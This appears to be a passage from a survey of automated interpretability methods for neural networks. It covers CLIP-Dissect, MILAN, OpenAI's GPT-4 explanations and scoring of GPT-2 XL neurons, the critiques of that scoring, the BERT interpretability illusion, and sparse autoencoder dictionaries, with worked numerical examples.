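A few months later, Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, showed that one could label units without collecting any human descriptions. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and an image's vector is close to that of a text that describes it. The method has three steps:

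1. Take any set of images and any list of words, and use CLIP to compute how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the images through the subject model and record the unit's average activation on each one.
3. Choose the word that best fits the images on which the unit is most active.

For the last step, Oikarinen and Weng first tried using cosine similarity to compare a unit's activations with each word's CLIP values over all the images. On the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the right answer is the name of the class, this found the exact name for only 15.9%, probably because the many images that barely activate a unit had too much influence. A version of the mutual-information rule found it for 95%. This version takes its probabilities from CLIP and gives slightly less weight to each successive image, from the most activating down to the 100th. It ignores the rest, so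 CLIP-Dissect depends on top-activating examples much as MILAN does.

However, it is much faster. It labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection. Users can change the vocabulary by editing a text file, and can replace CLIP with a better image-text model without any new training data. The method could also name things that none of the images showed. Using a set of small pictures that included no dogs, it assigned the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units.

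CLIP-Dissect gave up MILAN's open-ended language. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words, a far longer list than Broden's but still a list. No single word can express "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", one of MILAN's better descriptions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) also points out that CLIP-Dissect can't generate descriptions as MILAN does.

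CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in an image the unit is active, since it averages over the activation map. This makes it prone to naming an object instead of the property the unit detects. It gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and it completely missed one that was active on white backgrounds.

With the 20,000 words, CLIP-Dissect's labels for output units were closer to the class names than MILAN's were (similarity of 0.53 against 0.28). That comparison favors a method whose answers are single words, because class names are short nouns. The researchers also tested descriptions of hidden units. For each image, they found the unit that contributed most to the classifier's prediction and guessed the class from that unit's description alone. They were right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's.

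### A human-sounding description can still be wrong

With MILAN, an explanation counted as good if a person would also give it. Explanations could therefore include relations, parts and odd combinations that no list contained. But the people who wrote descriptions for MILANNOTATIONS saw only the 15 images that activated a unit most, and MILAN also used only those images. If a unit is active on brown dogs against dark backgrounds and inactive on all other dogs, a person who sees the 15 images may well write "dog faces". MILAN would then get a perfect score for writing the same, even though that description would be wrong about most pictures of dogs.

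Oikarinen and Weng found that their own labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images for a unit quite well, but that many images in the top 1% or 5% were only loosely related to the label.

In *CoSy*, Kopf and others tested each description by giving it to an image generator, showing the resulting pictures to the subject model, and comparing the unit's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. When they used the correct class names as descriptions of output units, the average score was at least 0.98. For 50 hidden units in each of six networks, MILAN's descriptions averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, and CLIP-Dissect's between 0.78 and 0.95.

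MILAN did badly, but the test was somewhat unfair to it. Some of its descriptions were phrases like "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, and CLIP-Dissect's word list included the names of the classes the networks were trained on. Still, a reader told that a unit detects "nothing" couldn't predict its activations either.

Even MILAN's correct descriptions could be vague. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, ran MILAN on 512 units from CLIP's image network, and it labeled 168 of them "text". GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, often named the specific word a unit responded to, or the subject the text came from, such as video games. A person shown pictures of lettering might also write "text", so agreement with human descriptions gives little reason to prefer the more specific answer.

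Hoang and colleagues therefore tested descriptions against close alternatives. For a unit described as "nfl team merchandise", they generated pictures of football merchandise and of similar items, such as tennis outfits with a team logo. The football pictures produced the higher activation in 98% of the pairs. By then some of MILAN's creators had built the agent MAIA. Atkinson and Feucht report that these researchers compared MAIA with MILAN by how well each system's descriptions predicted activations.

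## OpenAI, 2023: GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

On May 9, 2023, Bills and colleagues published an explanation of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4 wrote and scored all 307,200 explanations. The MILAN paper had measured how closely a description matched what people wrote about the same unit. The OpenAI team instead measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its explanation alone. This test needs no human descriptions, so the team could run it on a whole model. It can also catch an explanation that sounds right to people but is wrong about the neuron.

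### Turning activations into a short phrase

MILAN could highlight the regions of an image where a unit was active. For text, OpenAI's software used numbers. It listed each excerpt one token per line, with the neuron's activation next to the token, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Take the invented cold-weather neuron again and suppose that 6.1 is its highest activation. The sentence "The lake froze in January." then becomes:

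The 0, lake 1, froze 10, in 0, January 6, . 0

GPT-4 read several excerpts in this format, along with worked examples from other neurons, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. Typical phrases were "days of the week" and "color-related words". The excerpts were those that activated the neuron most strongly because, as Atkinson and Feucht report, these led to better explanations than random text did.

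### Predicting activations from the explanation

To test the phrase, the software gives it to GPT-4 in a new prompt, together with text that the explainer has not seen. The prompt leaves out the activations, and GPT-4, now acting as the scorer, predicts them. For each token, GPT-4 assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the software takes the weighted average. If GPT-4 gives 50% to 8, 30% to 9 and 20% to 10, the predicted activation is 8.7. A faster version puts the word "unknown" where each number would go and reads off the probabilities for the whole excerpt at once.

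The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations s:

score = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² × Σ (s_i − s̄)² )

Here i runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the two averages. Suppose the explanation is "words about cold weather" and the new text is "Snow fell on the road." All values are invented, and both averages are 2:

| Token | Real activation | Prediction | Real minus average | Prediction minus average | Product |
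|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| fell | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| on | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| road | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 45. The squares of the fourth column add up to 42 and those of the fifth to 62, so the score is 45 / √(42 × 62), or 0.88. If the explanation were "past-tense verbs", the scorer might predict 6 for "fell" and 0 for everything else, and the score would be 0.34.

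Correlation ignores scale, so the score would still be 0.88 if the scorer had halved all its predictions. The score also depends heavily on the largest activations. "Snow" alone contributes 35 of the 45, so the explanation scores well even though the scorer mostly missed "fell".

### Top-activating and random excerpts

The test uses ten excerpts per neuron. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, five contain some of the neuron's top activations and the other five are random samples from GPT-2 XL's training text.

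Random text alone would be more representative of what the model normally processes, but a neuron could stay near zero in every excerpt, and the correlation would then depend on tiny differences that the explanation was not meant to describe. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including top-activating excerpts. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it does, and the mixed score suggests how well the method would work if researchers had solved that problem.

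The mixed score therefore tends to overrate explanations. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to frozen lakes and more weakly to falling stock prices. The explainer is given only excerpts about lakes, the top-activating half of the test is also about lakes, and the five random excerpts will rarely mention the stock market. The explanation "frozen lakes" could then score very well even though it leaves out stock prices.

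### Two checks on the score

Bills and colleagues checked the simulation score in two ways.

For the first check, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called the result the ablation score. The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. For comparison, they also replaced the activations with the neuron's average activation, which removes all information about the text. The formula is

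ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with average activation)

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.002 on average and the constant average changes it by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010, or 0.8. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions no better than the constant would score 0. Atkinson and Feucht describe this as the gold standard among the paper's measures, but it took too much computation to use on every neuron. Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly used that.

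The ablation score involves an intervention, but it doesn't test a claim about how the neuron affects the output. In OpenAI's example of a neuron that activates on periods, an explanation that mentions only periods could get an ablation score of 1 whether the neuron counts sentences or signals that the next word should start with a capital letter.

The second check was for steganography, meaning explanations that only a language model can use. Bills and colleagues asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred those with higher scores. This is evidence that people can understand the high-scoring explanations, but weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, since people can also prefer an explanation because it is plausible.

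### Mostly low scores

OpenAI reported that its explanations of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the model's neurons. A correlation of 0.8 means the rescaled predictions account for 64% of the variance in the real activations.

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance, even on the generous mix of top-activating and random excerpts. OpenAI also found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, while GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones well.

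Scores fell in later layers, plausibly because neurons in early layers depend more on the current token, while later ones depend more on context. To test how well the token alone could predict activations, the researchers built a lookup table with each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. The table predicts the same value for "froze" in "The lake froze" and "The screen froze", so it does badly on neurons that distinguish the two. Dan Mossing used such comparisons to find neurons with less obvious behavior, including some that respond to similes.

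Contractors wrote explanations for some of the same neurons, and these were better than GPT-4's. Atkinson and Feucht report that GPT-4 was also a worse scorer than people. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was bad, that the scorer failed to apply a good one, or that the neuron had no short explanation.

The team then varied the size of each model. Average scores rose slowly as the explainer grew, and larger scorers simulated neurons better. Larger subject models got much lower scores, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose when the team trained subject models with different activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output), so part of the difficulty depends on the network's design.

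### Revised explanations and searched-for directions

GPT-4 often wrote explanations that were too broad. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao first noticed this, and he also found a neuron that responds to "don't stop". Top-activating examples alone can't rule out the broader explanation that such a neuron responds to the word "stop".

OpenAI's remedy was to have GPT-4 propose texts that might contradict its explanation. The software ran these texts through GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 revised the explanation based on the new activations. For the "don't stop" neuron, GPT-4 might propose "The bus stop is closed", find that the neuron doesn't activate, and narrow its explanation. OpenAI reported that revision raised scores. The loop was short compared with that of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's 2026 system, but it already had the explainer run experiments instead of only summarizing examples.

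Bills and colleagues also tried explaining something other than neurons. Starting from a random direction in a layer's activation space, their program repeated two steps:

1. Have GPT-4 explain the direction and predict its activations from the explanation.
2. Keep those predictions fixed and adjust the direction so that its real activations correlate better with them.

The second step is possible because the correlation changes smoothly as the direction rotates, so the program can calculate which way to turn it. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Only about 1.5% of neurons scored above 0.718.

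That is a large improvement, but a search for directions that are easy to explain will tend to find them. The result shows that a layer contains directions with much better explanations than its neurons have, but not that GPT-2 XL uses those directions in its computation. Net2Vec, which searched for combinations of image units that identify a concept, had the same limitation.

### The release, and the plan to automate alignment research

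OpenAI released the explanations and scores, a website for browsing them, and the code for explaining and scoring neurons with models on its public API. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, the data files for each neuron contain top-activating texts, random texts from several ranges of activation, and a completely random sample, so other researchers could test the explanations on more than the strongest examples. Johnny Lin later adapted OpenAI's prompts for newer models as Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which the site has used with GPT-4o to label units in Google's Gemma 2B.

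OpenAI saw explaining the neurons of GPT-2 XL as a first step toward automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. This automation was the "third pillar" of the company's approach to alignment. In the long run, OpenAI wanted models to form and test general hypotheses about a network as a human interpretability researcher would. It hoped to use such models to check its largest models, before and after deployment, for safety problems that might not be visible in their answers.

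The size experiments only partly support OpenAI's expectation that better models would write better explanations. Better explainers raised scores slowly, while larger subject models lowered them a lot. OpenAI planned to explain the largest models, which would work only if explainers improved faster than subject models became harder to explain. OpenAI acknowledged that these techniques were far from able to detect behavior like dishonesty.

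### Different datasets suggest different concepts

OpenAI's method also inherited a problem that researchers at Google had described two years earlier. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model that converts sentences into vectors. They called each of the 768 numbers in the final-layer vector for a whole sentence a neuron. Unlike MLP neurons, these have one activation per sentence instead of one per token. The researchers still interpreted them in the usual way, by looking for what the top-activating examples had in common.

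They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, question-answering passages from Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of these collections looked like this:

| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, with the date first |
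| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

Anyone who saw only the Quora sentences would have called this a neuron for song titles. The neuron was fairly typical. Two people looked at the ten top sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, and both found a pattern for 20 of them. Both found a pattern in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences, so they weren't just imagining most of the neurons' patterns. But across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

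Random directions did just as well as neurons, with both annotators finding a pattern for 27 of 33. In AlexNet, by contrast, Network Dissection had found 80% fewer unique detectors after a random rotation. The tests aren't equivalent, since Network Dissection required a match over a whole dataset and Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at only ten sentences at a time. Even so, a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron is special.

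Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often neighbors that resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning of its own. In another collection, the farthest sentences come from a different cluster. Some of the patterns also depended on the annotator. One person found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

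The researchers took 915 words that were common in all four collections and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% across all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one collection and far less in four. So BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, but most patterns found in one collection don't hold across the others.

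Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets. OpenAI's scoring used new excerpts, but they came from the same body of text as the excerpts in the explainer's prompt, so a neuron that behaves differently on other kinds of text could still get a high score. A more varied corpus should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion partly because their top-activating prompts come from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets, and every set of prompts included text from at least two of those datasets. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be most active in one specific context.

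Even within one dataset, top-activating examples give an incomplete picture of a neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a later study of image models, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different.

### Testing the best explanations on chosen words

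In September 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They chose 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8, so they were testing OpenAI's best results. Their first test, the observational mode, checked whether a neuron activates on everything that fits its explanation and on nothing else.

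For "color-related words", the test went roughly as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, such as "violet" and "magenta", and put each one in a sentence.
2. The researchers recorded whether the neuron was active on those words.
3. They searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one was related to color.

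The second step measures precision, the share of words fitting the explanation that also activate the neuron. The third measures recall, the share of activating words that fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Their harmonic mean, called the F1 score, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contained information about their neurons, but about a third of the words that fit an explanation didn't activate the neuron, and the explanation left out half of the words that did.

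GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week" but missed the role of the preposition "on". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" at the start of another. It often activated on a day that followed "on", and also on "Google" or "Facebook" in the same position. Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it was about as active on "drastic", "major" and "enormous". In most of the cases the researchers inspected, though, the words that the explanation didn't cover formed a coherent concept unrelated to it, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

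An explanation with errors like these can still get a high simulation score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but this lowers the simulation score only if the test text contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of including it. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation could get a perfect score. The observational mode avoids this by choosing test words from the explanation. EleutherAI, which later developed scorers that need less compute, used its "stop" example to make a similar criticism, that simulation scoring favors explanations with high recall over precise ones.

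Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All of them had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, the result gives no reason to trust an explanation that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8.

The test is strict in some respects. It counts any activation above zero, however weak, so an explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong activations can still score lower on recall. It also requires a yes-or-no answer about whether each word fits an explanation, and the explanations were often too vague for that. Over 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta or cheese. A simulation can predict a middling activation for "cheese", but that doesn't tell a person whether the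 neuron responds to cheese. Huang and colleagues suggested that explanations might be better written in a formal notation, such as a programming language.

### Swapping activations between prompts

In their second test, the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim that the neuron carries a concept the model uses to produce its output. Suppose the explanation is "years". GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record the neuron's activation on the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They call this swap an interchange intervention and measure how often the output changes as expected.

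They applied this to groups of neurons, since several neurons may carry the same concept together. They chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the explanations, and designed two tasks for each concept. In one, the model has to name a country's capital. In another, it has to put a verb in the past tense. For each task they made 256 pairs of prompts that the model could answer correctly. They then selected neurons from a layer in three ways:

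- by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept
- by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts
- at random.

For most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones, so the explanations would not have helped someone decide which neurons to edit. Neurons for numbers did somewhat better than random, but far worse than those chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so a relevant group of neurons existed, but selecting by explanation missed it. The comparison favors selection by activations a little, because that method used the test prompts themselves.

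Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer. Single neurons may still have a role, because if hundreds of neurons carry the year, the others can outweigh one that has been changed. A result from the observational mode also suggests that information about concepts was widely spread. A simple classifier trained on 16 neurons with explanations similar to the one under test reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one trained on 16 random neurons from a layer.

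### Limitations that OpenAI had already stated

OpenAI had already said in its announcement that the method explained a neuron's behavior only as a function of the input text, without explaining its downstream effects. The failed interventions are therefore consistent with OpenAI's claims, but they are a reason for caution in using the explanations to edit a model or to decide which neurons matter for a behavior.

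The low precision and recall are more damaging, because the explanations were meant to predict when a neuron activates. OpenAI had warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, since they describe a correlation without the mechanism behind it. But Huang and colleagues used ordinary words, and an explanation such as "days of the week" should hold for "Thursday."

OpenAI also said that short explanations might be the wrong format. A neuron could represent many concepts at once, or a single one for which people have no word. A low simulation score could mean that a neuron was like this or that GPT-4 had described it badly. In 2026, Goodfire returned to GPT-2 XL's neurons with newer models to see how many of the low scores came from bad descriptions. In 2023, the more common conclusion was that single neurons were the wrong unit to study. Huang and colleagues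 concluded this from their interventions, and OpenAI's own search for directions had also suggested it.

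## Anthropic's sparse dictionaries, 2023–2024: explanation scores as evidence for new units

If single neurons were the wrong unit, researchers needed a way to show that another unit was better. Within five months of OpenAI's release, two teams were using explanation scores to do this. Both trained sparse autoencoders on small language models, had a language model explain the features, and compared the scores with those of neurons or other directions. OpenAI had mainly used the scores to grade explanations, but these teams also treated them as evidence about units. This use assumes more, because an explanation can predict a feature's activations well even if the subject model doesn't use the feature.

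### A dictionary for 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. In such a small model, each feature has an almost linear effect on the output, so they could calculate which next tokens a feature makes more likely. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

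The Anthropic team had first tried to train models without superposition, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons stayed polysemantic because training favors a lower loss, and a neuron that responds to several contexts can give a lower loss than one that responds to only one. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

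So they left the model as it was and trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, f_i is the activation of feature i (never negative), and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term penalizes errors, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features. In the earlier example with three neurons, the vector at "froze" was (3.0, 5.2, 1.6). A dictionary that simply copied the neurons would need a total activation of 9.8 to reconstruct it, while the cold-weather and past-tense features need 5 + 2 = 7. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favors the two features. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, which is why the team had to test separately whether people could interpret the result.

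Anthropic's team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. In that dictionary, 168 features were never active across 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups from its analysis.

One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. No neuron does anything similar, and the one whose activations best match the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature and a few others like it because these features were easy to analyze.

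### A human rating out of 14

For a fairer sample, one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying on top-activating examples, the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit and then rated intervals separately, 412 in all:

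| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| Do the most active tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| Do the next tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, does a gap in effect size separate them from the rest? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 because a unit with full marks on the third question can't earn the point for the fourth. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Intervals with weaker activations fit the interpretations less well.

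The gap between 0 and 12 is very large, and the rubric covers effects as well as inputs, whereas OpenAI's score covered only inputs. But the scores come from one rater and one tiny model. Each neuron in such a small model may have to represent more concepts than a neuron in a large model does, so the score of 0 is weak evidence about neurons in other models.

### Claude as explainer and scorer

To cover more units, the team automated the comparison. Claude 2 explained each unit from 49 short examples, including weak activations, random text, and the tokens that most activated the unit, shown in other contexts. For a feature that responds to "the" in texts about machine learning, for instance, the examples also included "the" in other texts. This helps rule out explanations that are too broad, like "stop" for OpenAI's "don't stop" neuron.

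Claude then read only the explanation and predicted activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations, which compares their order instead of their sizes. Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons, which agreed with the human ratings.

A further test covered each unit's effect on the next token. Claude got the same explanation and a list of 100 tokens, and had to decide which ones the unit would plausibly promote. Half the tokens were random and half were among those the unit most promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The test excluded the ten most promoted tokens, which the explainer had seen.

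Anthropic summarized the work as evidence for "better units of analysis than individual neurons". How much better depends partly on the test text. Half of the activation test used text chosen to cover the unit's range of activation. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The team considered the reweighted score misleading because a feature is inactive on nearly all ordinary text, so a single false positive greatly lowers an explanation's score. That objection is reasonable, but the headline comparison still gives little evidence of how well anyone could predict features on ordinary text.

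### Comparison with other directions

Outscoring neurons is weak evidence for features if almost any other direction would also outscore neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, therefore compared features with four alternatives. They worked mainly on the residual stream of two small models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 and 410 million parameters. The alternatives were the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and ICA finds directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible.

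They used OpenAI's procedure, with GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the scorer. Scoring needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface didn't supply for GPT-4.

With 150 units per method, features had clearly higher average scores than all the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. Features did about as well as ICA in layer 4 and barely better than the alternatives in the last layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms, with the first five features in the layer-1 dictionary scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that late features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 was not given any information about those effects.

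They also tested directly how the features affect the model's predictions, using sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They changed a name in the sentence, recorded the feature activations, and copied some of them into the model as it processed the original sentence. Copying relatively few features moved the model's predictions closer to those for the changed sentence than copying the same number of PCA components did. This is better evidence that the model uses the features than the explanation scores are, though it comes from a single task.

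An average over features also can't show what a dictionary leaves out. In Pythia 70M, dictionaries of very different sizes had similar average scores, although the small ones reconstructed the activations less accurately. When the team replaced the activations of layer 2 with a dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so the reconstruction was missing a lot of useful information.

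### Millions of features in Claude and GPT-4

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. Only 12 million of these were alive, meaning active at least once in 10 million tokens, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024).

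For several features, the Anthropic team had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the activating texts fit a proposed interpretation, from 0 for an irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Texts that activated a feature strongly mostly got high ratings, and those that activated it weakly got lower ones. The ratings measure specificity (roughly, precision) but not recall.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI then trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Their autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. This replaced the penalty on total activation, which tends to shrink every activation toward zero. With this and some changes to the training, only 7% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead.

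Simulation was too expensive for scoring that many features. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. The cost made precision especially hard to measure, because a rare feature is inactive on most text and a scorer needs a lot of text to find false alarms. Gao and colleagues thought the "stop" problem would get worse as features became more specific.

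They turned to an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a program that writes explanations as patterns of tokens instead of English phrases. For a feature that responds to "don't stop", it might work like this:

1. Take a text that activates the feature, such as "Please don't stop".
2. Find the shortest ending that still activates it at no less than half the original strength. Here that is "don't stop".
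3. Replace each token in turn with a meaningless one. If the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Repeat for up to 16 texts and combine the patterns.

A computer can check such a pattern against large amounts of text with very little compute. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the pattern for a feature active on strings of digits in dates and codes had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Low scores can mean either that the feature is incoherent or that it responds to something no token pattern can express, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns.

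In GPT-2 small, the source of most of these measurements, the patterns worked best for large dictionaries with few features active at once. But allowing more active features, up to a point, gave the dictionary better detectors for known concepts such as sentiment, and removing a feature then affected fewer output tokens. Choosing a dictionary by explanation score alone would therefore have led to features with more diffuse effects.

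Gao and colleagues also showed that a common measure of completeness can overstate how much a dictionary captures. Bricken and colleagues had reported that their 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, compared with setting the layer to zero. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on the same kind of measure, but its baseline was zeroing the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. With the dictionary's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Gao and colleagues added that many activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

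### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

An autoencoder trained on activations might pick up patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked this by randomly shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a dictionary on its activations. Features from the shuffled model had a higher median score on predicting activations than those from the real one.

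The reason was that many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and did so more consistently than the real model's single-token features. Such features are very easy to explain. Among the other features, those from the real model scored higher. The real model also did better on the tests that involved effects. Jermyn rated its features higher, and its median on the test of promoted tokens was 74%, compared with 50%, or chance, for the shuffled model.

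This result was in an appendix. In January 2025 it became the subject of a paper first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which its authors revised a year later. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, as the paper is now called, trained dictionaries on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

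| Version | Difference from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Randomized, with embeddings | Random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the originals |
| Randomized, without embeddings | The same, but the model keeps its trained token vectors |
| Step 0 | The weights are those from before training began |
| Control | The weights are trained, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

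Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation vectors had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature and then took a fuzzing test, in which it judged from the explanation whether the right tokens were marked. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

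In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the control was close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomized versions did somewhat worse than the trained one. Training the dictionaries on a billion tokens instead of 100 million did not change the results qualitatively. A sample of 100 features could miss a small gap, but not one as large as Jermyn had found between features and neurons.

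In one of the paper's examples, a feature in the step-0 model is active on the word "trainers", whether it means coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Llama explained it as representing people who train others, along with units of measurement and abbreviations for technical standards. In a randomized model, a feature active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" got an explanation about people or entities with authority over something. So the explainer sometimes missed an obvious pattern, even though the average scores looked respectable.

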